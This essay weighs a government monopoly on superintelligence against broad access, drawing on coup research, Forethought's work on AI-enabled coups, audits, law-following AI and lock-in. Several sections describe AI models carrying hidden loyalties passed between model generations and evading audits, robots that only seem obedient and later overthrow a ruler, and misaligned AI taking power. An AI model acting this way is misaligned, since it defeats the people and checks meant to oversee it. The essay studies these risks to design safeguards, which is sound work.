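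*Superintelligence Strategy* has a separate plan for terrorists, since threats against data centers can't deter them if they don't have any. Governments would keep terrorists from getting or misusing powerful AI by tracking advanced chips, protecting model weights from theft, and requiring safeguards. Rival states could all do this while deterring one another, so the plan doesn't require a monopoly. But every state with a strong model would have to guard the weights, because one government can defeat the plan by letting its companies publish them.

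### What a leaking monopoly is worth

A government that fails to keep its monopoly may still reduce the risk of misuse, depending on who else gets the AI. In the worked example, where each holder had a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, fifty holders produced a misuse risk of 39.5%. If only four capable rival states also obtained the AI, there would be five holders and a risk of 4.9%. Supporters of the security case could reasonably call that a success, even though the monopoly had failed.

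Published weights are much worse for the security case, because they can reach thousands of groups at once, including some that want to cause a catastrophe. Once weights are published, the monopoly no longer protects anyone from that capability, but it can still keep newer capabilities from spreading for a while. If others would catch up in four months without a monopoly and two years with one, the government has lengthened Toner's adaptation buffer by twenty months.

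Leaks weaken a monopoly's protection against catastrophe more than they reduce the danger of concentrated power. A leaked model is usually an older one, which may be capable enough to help someone cause a catastrophe but too weak to help people restrain a government with a newer model. People could then face both a catastrophe and a government they can't resist, a combination that neither a perfect monopoly nor equal access would produce in quite this form.

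Leaks might even increase the government's power. After each one, officials could argue that they need to search more computers, question more researchers or keep the next model more secret, and sometimes they would be right. One precaution would be a law ending the monopoly on a capability, such as finding software flaws, once models that have it are freely available. Withholding it from courts, newspapers and hospitals would then do little to stop criminals, who could download it.

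## Whether the people in charge could seize power

Even if a government kept its superintelligence from leaking, the people running the project might use it against their own country. Rulers have always depended on soldiers to follow orders, officials to carry out policies and workers to keep the economy going, any of whom can refuse. Superintelligent AI could do all their work, and might refuse only what its developers had trained it to refuse.

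### The soldiers who stalled

On the night of December 3, 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly, which his opponents controlled. The Assembly had the power to demand an end to martial law, so Yoon needed to keep its members from voting. The Diplomat's *The Martial Law Crisis* (2025) describes how the operation broke down. A colonel in the Capital Defense Command refused three times to let helicopters carrying special forces enter Seoul's airspace because nobody had explained the mission clearly, which delayed them by more than 40 minutes. The commander of the 1st Airborne Brigade kept the live ammunition in his possession and told his troops to avoid contact with civilians.

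Other soldiers went to the National Election Commission with orders to deal with its servers. They believed the orders were illegal and stalled, partly by eating instant noodles at a nearby convenience store, according to The Korea Times (2024). Meanwhile, 190 of the Assembly's 300 members got into the Assembly building and all voted to end martial law, including 18 from Yoon's own party. Yoon gave in about six hours after his declaration. In February 2026 a court sentenced him to life in prison for leading an insurrection, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported.

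The Assembly's legal power would not have been enough by itself. I-CONnect's *Testing Democratic Resilience* points out that an earlier president ignored a similar vote in 1952. In 2024 many soldiers and police officers obeyed half-heartedly, and some actively resisted. If an AI trained to obey the president had controlled Seoul's airspace, the special forces might have arrived before enough members did.

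### Why coups succeed or fail

About half of all coup attempts succeed. In *Seizing Power*, the political scientist Naunihal Singh studied every known attempt from 1950 to 2000. He counted an attempt as successful if it displaced the government for at least a week and the new government was substantively different (Anderson 2016, *A Dissertation on the Strategic Logic of Military Coups*). By that standard, 238 of 471 attempts succeeded. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project*, which uses its own definitions and runs to early 2026, lists 472 successful coups and 408 failed attempts.

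Singh argues that a coup is a coordination game, in which each person wants to do what the others are doing. Suppose each of ten commanders will join a coup only if he expects at least five others to join. All of them will join if they expect the coup to succeed, and none will if they expect it to fail, even if their opinions of the government are the same in both cases. Plotters therefore rush to seize broadcasting stations and announce that they have already won, which Singh calls "making a fact".

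The plotters of the 1991 Soviet coup had far more force than Boris Yeltsin's supporters. But Yeltsin's side persuaded the public and the army that soldiers were deserting the plotters in large numbers. The plotters became almost certain that their troops would disobey, and called off their attack on the parliament.

Singh found that coups led from the top of the military succeed much more often than those led by lower-ranking officers, and Albrecht, Koehler and Schutz (2021) found the same in *Coup Agency and Prospects for Democracy*. Singh's explanation is that generals can more easily convince everyone that the coup has already won. Sutton (2016), in a review of *Seizing Power*, suggests that they may just command more force. Either explanation is worrying for a state monopoly on superintelligence, because the people in charge of it would have both authority and force.

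Singh also concludes that ideology and civilians hardly matter, but Orbach (2017) disagrees in *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups*. When junior officers occupied central Tokyo in 1936, some senior officers sympathized with them, but no one important could support them after the emperor ordered the army to put them down. In 2016, Turkish plotters took over a television station and broadcast to the nation, as Singh's theory implies they should. President Erdoğan responded through an aide's phone, and angry crowds surrounded the tanks. These cases suggest that soldiers care about who has the right to rule as well as who will win, and that civilians can influence them.

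Officers' expectations of one another also help protect stable governments. In the model in *Coordination, Learning, and Coups* (Little 2017), officers learn from failed coups that the regime is strong. Even dissatisfied officers may then stay loyal, because each expects the others to do the same. A government with an AI army might not have this protection, because copies of one model with the same instructions would not need to guess what the other copies would do.

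Yoon's attempt was a self-coup, in which a leader who already holds office illegally takes power from other parts of the government. The political scientists John Chin and Joe Wright, writing in Asia Times, counted 46 self-coup attempts by democratically elected leaders since 1945, a third of them in the past decade. More than four in five succeeded. Their list includes Donald Trump's failed attempt to pressure local officials and the vice president into overturning the 2020 US election. Most failures happen when military and party leaders defect.

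The success rate of four in five probably overstates how many presidents could become dictators if they tried, because leaders usually make an attempt only when they expect to win. Chin and Wright also say that self-coups are unusual in long-established democracies. But the figures show that a leader who won one election may not respect the next.

Refusals help protect a country from a coup partly because a coup needs so many people. If a plot depends on 20 people, and each independently has a 10% chance of refusing in a way that ruins it, the plot has only a 12% chance of avoiding such a refusal. That chance rises to 59% if obedient AI replaces 15 of the people, and to 100% if it replaces all 20.

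### Three ways AI could help someone seize power

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines how a small group, or even one person, could use AI to seize power. It considers AI that is better than the best human experts at skills such as weapons development, strategic planning and hacking, and that can control robots able to replace soldiers. The danger is that such AI could be openly loyal to a leader, secretly loyal to someone, or available only to a few people. A state monopoly affects each of these three dangers differently.

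The simplest way for leaders to seize power with AI is to make it openly loyal to them. Today's military AI follows instructions, and its human operators are responsible for obeying the law. If robots replace the operators and nobody changes this arrangement, the robots will follow illegal orders too. A president could argue that military robots should obey the commander in chief, and a threat of war would make it hard to insist on delaying their deployment. In *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, an interview on the podcast AXRP, Davidson said that current American law might allow robots loyal to the president, though he thinks they would violate the spirit of the Constitution.

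Davidson thinks a president could stage a coup if 10% of the army's robots were loyal to the president and the other 90% were designed to do nothing in a constitutional crisis. Solving the technical problem of making AI do what its operators want wouldn't help, because a would-be dictator needs a reliably obedient army. If the robots only seemed obedient, the coup might still succeed, and the AI could later overthrow the dictator.

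A state monopoly probably makes open loyalty somewhat more likely, because a government that builds its own models doesn't need a supplier's agreement. A president could also demand loyal robots from private suppliers, and Davidson expects a few competing companies to have little bargaining power against the government. But a company can put limits in its contract that the government can't change alone, and a public refusal would at least warn Congress.

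The head of an AI project is in the best position to give its models a hidden loyalty, especially once AI has replaced most of the project's engineers. Each generation of models could then help pass the loyalty on to the next, until the army was using models that had it. The 2025 Forethought report judged this very difficult to do unnoticed, because it would take a lot of technical work and the deception would be easy to discover.

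Davidson adds that an auditor with a better test might discover the loyalty years later in an old copy of the model. He also says that an automated army would consist of hundreds of different systems, and that it might be very hard to design them all so that one person could secretly take control. He expects that truly superintelligent AI could eventually plan around the risk of discovery, but he doesn't know how hard the design problem would be.

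A state monopoly greatly increases the risk of hidden loyalties, because nobody outside the project would have AI good enough to check its work. If the project checked its models with its own AI, the checker might have the same loyalty. Davidson thinks that even two separate projects would provide much of the protection. One project's AI could control a robot, for example, while the other's could shut it down. If each had an independent 5% chance of a hidden loyalty, the chance that both did would be only 0.25%, and even then they might be loyal to different people. But the risks would not be independent if both projects used the same AI to build their models.

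The last danger is that only a few people have access to the strongest AI. It could help them win elections, find loopholes in the law, hack the army's robots or secretly build their own weapons. Davidson is less sure that this access alone would be enough for a coup. He expects plotters to use the AI mainly to work out how to get loyal systems into the army and the government.

A state monopoly creates this danger almost by definition. The Forethought report warns that centralization could give a project a lead of many years. If several companies each restricted their best models to a few executives, those executives would still face rivals with similar AI. Inside a state project, access could narrow over time, because human researchers would no longer need the models once AI did the research.

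Someone other than the president could take power. In one of the report's invented scenarios, the US government centralizes AI development in Project Prometheus and appoints Dr. Nathan Reeves to run it. Reeves replaces the researchers with AI that obeys only him. The army then adopts systems secretly loyal to Reeves, and he eventually orders robots to surround the White House.

### Davidson's estimate

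Davidson put the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at 10%, but called the number "very made up". He expects a very small number of companies to develop superintelligence, and thinks the government could gain a lot of control over the technology if it tried. He expects company leaders to want more influence, but thinks that probably none of them would do something really egregious, such as making an AI secretly loyal to them. He also doubts that this would work technically.

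He suggested giving each of two such uncertain steps a 40% probability, for a combined 16%, which he said was roughly in the range of his estimate. While explaining this, he wondered whether the number should be higher, because a coup could come from either a company or the president. If each route independently had a 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one would succeed is 19%.

The estimate is a judgment by someone who has studied the subject closely, but the exact number deserves little weight. Davidson's number also covers every way the United States might organize AI development, so it doesn't directly support the 10% takeover risk in the worked example, which was for a lone holder. If a single project and several projects were equally likely, an average of 10% could mean 15% with one and 5% with several. The Forethought report says only that the risk is significantly higher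 with a single project.

### Presidents and chief executives

A supporter of a state monopoly can reply that company leaders might seize power too, and that nobody elected them. Courts, Congress and elections constrain an American president, whereas a chief executive may answer only to a board of directors. On this view, leaving superintelligence with companies is the greater risk.

The two kinds of leader would start with different advantages.

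| | Head of state | Head of an AI company |
|---|---|---|
| Access to the strongest AI | Has to get it from companies or build it | Already has it |
| Loyal AI in the army | Can demand it openly | Has to hide the loyalty |
| Main opposition | Courts, legislators, voters, disobedient officials | The state, rival companies, the company's own staff |
| Precedents | Dozens of successful self-coups | Very few, mostly by rich foreign companies in poor countries |

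A state monopoly would keep company leaders from using the strongest AI to seize power, but it would also give the president direct access to that AI, and the lack of such access is the president's main disadvantage compared with them. The government can send the police or the army to stop a chief executive who tries to take over the country, whereas stopping a president would require somebody to persuade those forces to disobey. The police and the army would no longer be enough to stop a company whose AI became strong enough to defeat the state, and at that point a government might reasonably want control of the AI.

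Davidson thinks today's safeguards are so poor that a centralized government project, carefully designed to prevent coups, could be safer than leaving companies as they are. He would still prefer several projects under strict regulation. His argument is a fair answer to people who think private ownership is enough protection, but it gives little support to a state monopoly unless the monopoly's designers make preventing coups a priority from the start.

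### What would keep the checks working

*AI-Enabled Coups* proposes many checks on an AI project and admits that a powerful leader might remove some of them. It argues for adopting them anyway, because some couldn't be removed without other people's consent and some people would seize power only if they had an easy opportunity. A leader who had to remove a safeguard openly would also warn everyone else. These reasons are convincing for the early stages of a project. Later, the people enforcing the checks need to control something that the project can't replace.

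*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) recommends that Congress create a board of technical experts with the power to approve or block new training runs and any expansion of AI systems' permissions. The project would also have internal auditors, whistleblower protections, and a formal way for researchers to dissent anonymously through a representative. A separate division would plan for emergencies, including an attempt by insiders to seize power.

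The board could stop a reckless manager, but it would not command any soldiers. South Korea's Assembly won because the armed forces accepted its vote. Decisions by the board or Congress would similarly depend on officials and guards being willing to disconnect the project when its leaders refused to stop.

Warnings also have to reach the right people quickly. Under Hastings-Woodhouse's plan, reports of dangerous capabilities would go to the board, chosen officials in the executive branch, and the project's audit and risk teams. If the president were plotting to seize power, some of those officials might be involved, so members of Congress from both parties should get the reports too, as the Forethought paper recommends. To speed up the reports, Hastings-Woodhouse suggests copying a Cold War system called CRITIC, which in its first year cut the time that critical intelligence took to reach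 the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. A warning that took nine and a half hours would have arrived after South Korea's martial law had ended.

Another check is to divide authority over the AI. Several people might have to approve each use of a model without safeguards, or human officers might each command only a small group of robots. Judges could veto unlawful orders. How much this helps depends on who chooses the officials. If a coup requires five people to agree and each independently has a 20% chance of agreeing, the chance that all five agree is about 0.03%. If a president picks five loyalists who each have an 80% chance of agreeing, it rises to about 33%.

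Divided authority lasts longer if it is built into the machines. The Forethought report suggests a simple, hard-wired off-switch for autonomous weapons that does not depend on the AI's judgment. Courts or state governments could keep some of these switches, which would let them stop an army without having one. This is a good idea as long as the project can't remove the switches first. Foreign enemies would also try to use them, so the army would resist having many.

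The report tentatively proposes a simpler rule, that autonomous weapons should never fire on a country's own citizens. Only human soldiers would deal with an insurrection. They could refuse orders, and that kind of refusal helped save South Korean democracy, so this is among the most promising proposals. But the country would have to keep enough human soldiers and prevent the president from changing the weapons' instructions.

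Outside audits could detect hidden loyalties if auditors had full access to the models, the training data and the code. Auditors could also record a fingerprint of each approved model, a short string computed from its weights that would change if anyone altered them. The fingerprint would help only if outsiders could inspect the computers, because the project could otherwise show them the approved model and run a different one. Under a monopoly, the auditors would also need trusted AI nearly as capable as the project's own. They would have the best chance of detecting hidden loyalties early on, while human experts still understood how the models worked.

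Giving Congress, the courts and opposition parties equal access to AI would make it harder for a president to outmaneuver them. The report recommends wide access to AI that is good at strategy. It would restrict weapons-design capabilities to a small group supervised by several government bodies, and give hacking capabilities first to the people who protect critical systems.

The project could switch off Congress's access to the AI in an emergency unless Congress had its own copy and enough computers to run it. Even with identical models, an executive branch that could run a million copies would have a large advantage over a Congress that could run a thousand.

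### Training AI to refuse

If AI replaces the soldiers and officials who might refuse an order, developers could try to train the AI to refuse instead. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) examines a proposal of this kind by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, who want AI agents to obey the law first and their users second. They worry about "AI henchmen" that serve their masters whether or not this is legal. The paper supports the aim but objects that developers can't simply program a trained model to be incapable of crime, because its behavior doesn't follow fixed rules.

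The law can be unclear. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) notes that many laws depend on a person's intent, which is hard to apply to AI, and that existing laws were not written for the actions of billions of AI agents. In a constitutional crisis, authorities may also disagree about what is legal. The colonel in Seoul refused to let the helicopters in because the mission was unclear. No court had yet ruled on Yoon's declaration, so an AI that refused only clearly illegal orders might have let them in.

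Leaders can also gain power legally. In 2017 Bolivia's president, Evo Morales, got around his term limit with the courts' approval. Chin and Wright don't count this as a coup, because the procedure was constitutional, though they say it may have harmed democracy. A law-following AI would presumably have helped him. Davidson suggests that AI could predict how the Supreme Court would rule if its judges acted in good faith. This would stop a president from controlling the AI just by filling the court with loyalists, but the AI would have to decide what good faith required.

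Too much obedience to the law could also be harmful. Davidson's interviewer, Daniel Filan, pointed out that the United States began by breaking away from Britain illegally. Davidson agreed that strictly following the law might make some good changes impossible. He added that a country can't automate its army without settling, at least implicitly, which side the army would take in a constitutional crisis.

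Anthropic has tried a broader rule. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic uses in training, describes the values and behavior the company wants from its Claude models. It compares Claude to a soldier who might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters, and tells Claude to refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately. The law review article *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* quotes the next sentence: "This is true even if the request comes from Anthropic itself."

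This rule could cover some legal power grabs, which a purely law-following AI would assist. It is also more demanding, because the AI has to judge whether a use of power is legitimate. Anthropic wrote the constitution for its mainline, general-access models and acknowledges that some specialized models don't fully fit it, so the constitution gives no assurance about a model the company might build for an army. It also would not bind a government project.

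Anthropic can also change the rule. *The Enlightened Absolutists* objects that the company writes, interprets and enforces the constitution, and "can rewrite it tomorrow". *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* says it is too early to make amendments difficult, but notes that the constitution doesn't specify who has to approve them. A government with a monopoly would have the same power over its own AI's rules. Training an AI to refuse therefore protects better against officials who only use the model than against leaders who control its training.

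Developers could make the refusals harder to remove. The Forethought paper recommends that AI systems used for research refuse to create hidden loyalties or help anyone get around the project's security. A leader who wanted to retrain the AI would then need human engineers, who could also refuse. The project would have to keep some of its work outside the AI's control and continue to employ enough independent people to do it, even after AI became much better and cheaper.

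### Whether the project should be secret

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, argues that developing AGI in secret would be dangerous for two reasons. Only a few safety researchers could study it, so they might miss a flaw that outside scientists would have found. And a small group could decide what the AI should do, and use it to gain power, before most people knew it existed.

The argument that the people in charge could seize power is especially strong for a state monopoly, because a government can keep its project secret. Congress can't demand access to a model it doesn't know about, and voters can't punish a president for a project that stays secret until after the election. Secrecy also makes it harder for opponents to coordinate. A hundred officials might each have doubts but keep quiet because none of them knows that the others would support an objection.

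Supporters of the security case have good reason to want some secrecy, to stop rivals from stealing the model. But a project can keep its weights and training methods secret while disclosing what its AI can do, what rules it follows, and who is using the computers. None of these disclosures would let a thief copy the model. Where publication would be too dangerous, the Forethought report proposes sharing the information with many employees, independent experts and legislators from all major parties.

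Disclosure also has risks. Evidence that the United States was close to superintelligence could lead China to race faster or attack the data centers. Disclosure could also reassure China about the project's limits, but only if China believed it. Classified briefings would reveal less to rivals but make it harder for worried legislators to rally the public. Kokotajlo's argument is therefore a stronger objection to hiding a project's existence and capabilities than to hiding technical details.

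Whistleblowers could reveal a plot that official reports left out, but a project that relied on AI instead of staff would have fewer of them. If each of 1,000 employees independently had a 0.5% chance of exposing a plot, somebody would almost certainly do so. With only ten employees, the chance would be about 5%. The Forethought paper suggests that the AI itself alert outsiders when someone asks for help with a coup. That could partly make up for the loss of whistleblowers, but a leader planning a coup would have a strong reason to remove the feature first. It would be safer to require disclosure while the project still employs many people who can tell whether its reports are true.

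## Which mistakes would be permanent

Both sides warn of permanent mistakes. Supporters of a state monopoly point out that nobody can recall a model once its weights have spread, while supporters of broad access reply that a ruler who alone controls superintelligence may be impossible to remove. Both could be right, so it matters which harm would last longer and which would be worse.

### A release and a ruler

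A developer cannot take back a model after publishing it, but the harm the model does may be temporary. If the model can design dangerous viruses, the danger lasts until people have vaccines, air filters or other defenses good enough to stop those viruses. Even after the Black Death killed at least a third of Europe's people in about five years, the population recovered within roughly two centuries. But human extinction would be permanent, and the spread of mirror bacteria through the world's soil might be too.

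A state monopoly starts out reversible. In the first year, Congress could vote to end the project, its engineers could quit, and soldiers could refuse to protect it. Ending it becomes harder as AI replaces these people, and it may become impossible without anyone noticing.

Restricting a model first therefore does keep more options open, as advocates of the security case argue, but only for the government. Citizens who later wanted the model shared would have to persuade officials who might no longer need to listen to them.

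80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* suggests that what the philosopher Toby Ord calls an "enforced unrecoverable dystopia" could be as bad as extinction, or possibly worse, if it truly lasted forever. Most catastrophes from misuse would fall well short of extinction. If one in fifty did permanent damage, while one in five AI-backed dictatorships lasted indefinitely, dictatorship would be the greater source of permanent harm unless catastrophes were more than ten times as likely as dictatorships. Nobody knows either fraction, but the one for dictatorships depends on whether AI could remove what has ended them in the past.

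### How dictatorships have ended

Authoritarian government doesn't need AI to survive. Egorov and Sonin (2024) call it the dominant form of government throughout human history, and note that the share of non-democracies fell sharply when the Soviet system collapsed but has since stabilized. Individual dictatorships do end, however, and in several ways.

| Cause | Example | What AI could change |
|---|---|---|
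| Death and succession | China after Mao died in 1976 | AI could keep applying a dead ruler's wishes, or help medicine keep the ruler alive |
| A split in the elite | Portugal in 1974, when army officers overthrew the regime | AI could replace the officers and officials |
| Popular revolt | Iran in 1979, after mass protests and strikes | Strikes would do little harm, and AI police might never change sides |
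| Foreign defeat | Germany in 1945 | A country far ahead in AI might have no rival able to defeat it |
| Economic failure | Indonesia in 1998, during a financial crisis | AI could keep the state rich even if most citizens were poor |

The economist Bryan Caplan argues in "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), that the most extreme dictatorships could have lasted much longer. Hitler faced no serious internal opposition once he was dictator, and only military defeat removed the Nazis. Stalin and Mao ruled until they died, and their successors then relaxed the system. Khrushchev freed most of Stalin's slave laborers, and Deng Xiaoping moved China toward a market economy.

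Caplan argues that these systems ended because new leaders lost faith in them, not because they were unworkable. Communist rule was very secure while Stalin and Mao were starving millions of people, and reform began when conditions were comparatively good. The leaders lost faith partly because they could see that people in freer countries were richer and happier. A regime could hide this by closing its borders, but it would then miss out on foreign ideas and fall behind its rivals.

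A totalitarian world government would have no rivals to fall behind and no better country for its officials to envy. Caplan estimated a 5% chance that one would emerge within 1,000 years and last at least another 1,000. His estimate dropped to 0.1% if the number of countries didn't fall, and rose to 25% if only one remained. If we ignore the cases in between, these numbers imply about a 20% chance of a single world state. He admitted to guesswork, but the spread in his estimates shows how much he relied on outside rivals to keep tyranny temporary.

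Caplan thought better surveillance would add little to a regime's control, because the Soviet Union after Stalin kept its people afraid by jailing only a few thousand dissidents a year. In his view, the main threat to the regime was a secret skeptic rising to the top of the party, and he worried that governments might use brain scans or genetic screening to keep such people out. AI offers a simpler solution, since a government that replaces party officials with AI doesn't have to test their loyalty.

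Death may matter less than Caplan believed. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, cites an analysis by Anders Sandberg, which found that the average dictator would rule only four years longer without aging. But ending aging could extend reigns much more if AI removed other dangers too. Suppose a dictator has an 8% chance each year of losing power to a coup, revolt or invasion, and a 2% chance of dying. The average reign is about 10 years. It rises to 12.5 years if AI removes only death, and to 50 if AI removes only the other dangers. If AI removes them all, the reign continues indefinitely in this simple model.

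### Preserving a regime's goals

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that AGI would make it technically feasible for an institution to pursue almost any set of goals for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. They don't claim that anyone is likely to build such an institution. It would have to store its goals accurately, find agents that carried them out faithfully, and defend itself against everyone else.

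Writing preserves goals poorly, because nobody can ask the drafters of an old constitution what they would have thought about new technology. An AI could learn the views of an institution's founders in great detail and answer such questions centuries later. The institution could protect this AI from damage by keeping many copies and correcting any that differed from the majority.

Suppose each copy of a digit has an independent 1% chance of becoming wrong in a given year, and a computer compares the copies every year. With three copies, the chance that most are wrong is about 0.03% a year. With eleven, it is less than one in two billion. Large files need more copies, but each additional copy reduces the risk so much that storage is the easy part. The copies would have to be far apart so that one earthquake or bomb couldn't destroy most of them.

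Carrying out the goals is harder, because an AI has to keep learning about the world and might change its values as it learns. For important decisions, the institution could start fresh copies of the original AI, give each the facts in a different order, and see whether they agreed. It could also frequently reset the AI systems that did routine work and have other systems supervise them. A very cautious institution might ban philosophy or halt technological progress so that its AI never faced a question the founders hadn't considered.

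To defend itself, a world-dominating institution would mainly have to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction, creating a rival power or escaping into space. In 2022, about $10 an hour bought computing power that Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman consider similar to or greater than a human brain's. At that price, having an AI watch each of 8 billion people around the clock would cost about $700 trillion a year, several times the world's output. If the price fell sixfold every decade, the slow end of the range they cite, this surveillance would cost about $20 trillion a year after twenty years. They doubt that a regime would need to watch everyone so closely.

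### Why lock-in might fail

The three authors are confident about storing goals and defending the institution, but less sure that its AI would stay faithful. Holden Karnofsky has argued that this could be the most important century in history, partly because AI might lock in a society's features for billions of years. But in the Cold Takes post *Weak point in “most important century”*, he calls lock-in a weak point of his argument and describes his main discussion of it as "pretty hand-wavy".

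Copying protects an AI's values from random damage, but not from a mistake that all the copies share. If a clever argument persuades one copy to abandon the regime's principles, it may persuade the others too. Varying what each copy learns would help, though the regime couldn't test its AI against arguments that nobody had thought of yet. Banning new ideas would avoid the problem, but only if no rival was free to develop them.

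Rivals are another obstacle. In his chapter, Caplan doubted that the first country to achieve a breakthrough in AI could keep it to itself long enough to take over the world. His doubt is supported by the fact that today's closed models have only a short lead and weights are difficult to protect. If the United States and China both had superintelligence, each could undermine the other, and officials in the less free country could see that the other was better.

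This protection disappears if both countries become tyrannies. Caplan gives the example of George Orwell's *1984*, in which three totalitarian empires keep one another in power. Their elites see nothing better abroad, and constant war keeps up their enthusiasm. A reader of Caplan's summary on Econlib (2005) objected that under a world government, a would-be dictator would have no foreign enemy to use as a justification for extraordinary powers.

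80,000 Hours suggests that people who worry about AI turning on them may be less willing to use it to seize power. A dictator who keeps human officers as a precaution against this still risks a coup. But a dictator who trusts a misaligned AI might lose power to it, and nobody else would regain their freedom. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman expect that if people fail to align AI, the likely result is rule by misaligned systems rather than a return to ordinary politics.

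They also concede that perhaps almost nobody would want an institution whose goals they couldn't later change themselves. A dictator might therefore set up the institution so that only the dictator could change its goals.

A regime wouldn't have to solve all of these problems at once. It could first make itself stable for a few decades and use that time to prepare for the next few centuries. The objections therefore cast more doubt on a regime lasting a million years than on one lasting a hundred. With a 1% chance of falling each year, a regime has about a 37% chance of surviving a century, which is long enough for nearly everyone alive at its start to die under it.

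### Losing leverage without a coup

Citizens could lose control of their government even if nobody seized power. *The Intelligence Curse* (2025) argues that governments and companies have selfish reasons to care about ordinary people, who earn them money and can threaten their hold on power, for example by voting or rebelling. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) points out that states also depend on people as soldiers and officials. If AI did all this work, elections could continue while politicians had less and less reason to care about voters.

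Oil states suggest how a government might come to depend less on its people. Carnegie Council's *The Resource Curse* explains that a small group of foreign experts can extract a country's oil, so the regime has little incentive to invest in its people's education or health. Companies paid 11.5% of the average rich country's government revenue in 2022, according to *The Intelligence Curse*, whereas oil provides about 30% in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia. If AI companies came to pay most taxes, governments would similarly depend less on having healthy, educated workers, and AI, unlike oil, can't run out. A state monopoly could also free the government from depending on the companies, because the government would own the source of the money.

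*The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* doubts that the link between taxation and representation is so crucial. Pensioners do little paid work, but many democracies treat them generously because they vote. Norway was a democracy long before it found oil, and it has remained one. Countries with strong institutions might therefore keep them after automation.

A government that canceled pensioners' votes today would still need their children, who work as soldiers, nurses and tax officials. If AI did all those jobs, the government wouldn't need the children either, and everyone's vote would count only as long as whoever controlled the AI respected it.

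Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people lose influence while still living well, from absolute disempowerment, in which they can't secure even their basic needs. Taxing AI to pay everyone an income is the obvious way for the state to prevent poverty, but it makes people more dependent on the state. If a family gets 95% of its income from the government, an official can stop a single payment to punish its members for protesting.

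### Whether broad access would restore it

Broad access would restore some of this leverage. In *New 80k problem profile*, Hadshar worries that people could lose the ability to understand what is happening, perhaps quite early, and would then probably lose every later struggle. Independent AI advisers could help them understand a thousand-page bill or find others who share their complaints. A model a year or two out of date might be good enough for much of this.

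Access does less to make the government depend on its citizens. Suppose everyone can run the same model, but the government owns 99% of the computing power. The citizens' AI can then do only 1% of all AI work, and the government would hardly miss it. If citizens and local businesses owned half of the computing power, suppressing them could cost the government a large part of its tax revenue. Citizens' economic leverage would therefore depend on owning chips and data centers, which, unlike model weights, can't be copied for free. The owners would also need some protection against confiscation.

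A great advantage of open weights is that even a dictator can't recall them. The best models to publish as a safeguard against dictatorship would be good at informing and organizing people but bad at designing weapons. They might help people notice early that someone was building an army of robots, though they wouldn't defeat it.

### Whether abundance would make a dictatorship tolerable

According to the essay on offense-dominant weapons, abundance would probably let most people live well even under a dictator, because most humans care about others at least a little. A misaligned AI might have no wish to support them. On this view, the worst likely result of a monopoly is a comfortable life without political power, while the worst result of proliferation is that everyone dies.

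The arithmetic is plausible if growth is fast enough. Paying each of 8 billion people $100,000 a year would cost $800 trillion, about seven times the world's current output. If output grew a thousandfold, the payments would cost less than 1% of it. A commenter on Hadshar's post adds that people with galaxies to spend would care so little about extra luxuries that their altruism would matter much more than their selfish desires.

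If a small group ruled, only a few of its members would have to be generous. If each of nine rulers independently had a 20% chance of being willing to support everyone, there would be an 87% chance that at least one was willing. The others might want to stop paying, but the author argues that a generous ruler with a weapon that is hard to defend against could threaten to retaliate, as North Korea uses its nuclear weapons to deter the United States.

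That answer undermines the case for monopoly because it requires several rulers who can each cause a catastrophe independently. A monopoly is supposed to remove that danger, but with only one ruler, nobody is left to make the threat.

Abundance also means that rulers would lose little by being cruel. 80,000 Hours accepts that rulers who could never lose power would have less reason to torture dissidents or restrict speech, but notes that spite and fanaticism could still motivate them. It also thinks people willing to seize power are likely to have other bad traits. The Khmer Rouge killed about a quarter of Cambodia's people in four years, and an AI-backed regime with similar aims might never fall.

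The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, quoted in *The Intelligence Curse*, compared two autocracies with similar oil and gas income per person. In Oman, where the ruler was generous with the wealth, child deaths fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, the president's small circle kept the money, most people remained extremely poor, and child deaths fell only from 263 to 109.

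Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers decide how much welfare to provide partly based on threats to their power. Oman's Sultan Qaboos took over in 1970 during a rebellion, so he had a selfish reason to win people's loyalty. A ruler with an invincible AI army would have no such reason, so the optimistic view depends on the ruler's kindness alone. We can't tell from two oil states how often kindness would be enough.

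Even a kind ruler could make moral mistakes. A generous Victorian with permanent power might have fed everyone and still denied women the vote. Hadshar mentions the view that any dictator would reflect carefully and end up doing good, but also the worry that a single ruler might have odd values or fail to reflect. A superintelligent adviser could explain the best arguments, but the ruler could tell it to stop. Those who suffer from the mistake would have no power to make the ruler listen. They might even be minds that the ruler doesn't realize matter, such as conscious AI systems.

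Many people also value self-government for its own sake, and would feel wronged by a ruler who gave them everything except a say in government. *The Intelligence Curse* describes its best case as a richer, more unequal and static version of Norway, where everyone lives well but nobody without a lot of capital can affect the wider world. Most people would probably prefer that to extinction. But abundance makes a decent life under a dictator more likely without guaranteeing it, so it doesn't really limit how bad the outcome could be. The essay also favors having governments permanently guarantee everyone's welfare and political rights when superintelligence first appears.

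### A temporary monopoly

As a compromise, a government could keep superintelligence to itself only until the world is ready to share it. In the meantime, its AI could design vaccines, prove that important software is secure and help install other defenses.

*AGI and World Government* (Forethought, 2026) gives another reason for the time limit on Forethought's proposed international project. The founders could write a better constitution for a possible world government after more thought and with help from advanced AI.

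Temporary power has a mixed record. For about three centuries, the Roman Republic appointed dictators for up to six months to deal with emergencies, and they nearly always stepped down. Then Sulla took the office without a time limit in 82 BC, and Caesar became dictator for life in 44 BC. Caplan notes that totalitarian movements also called their brutality transitional, and that it soon became a way of life. With AI, there might always be another weapon that nobody could yet defend against, so officials would have a plausible reason to put off giving up power.

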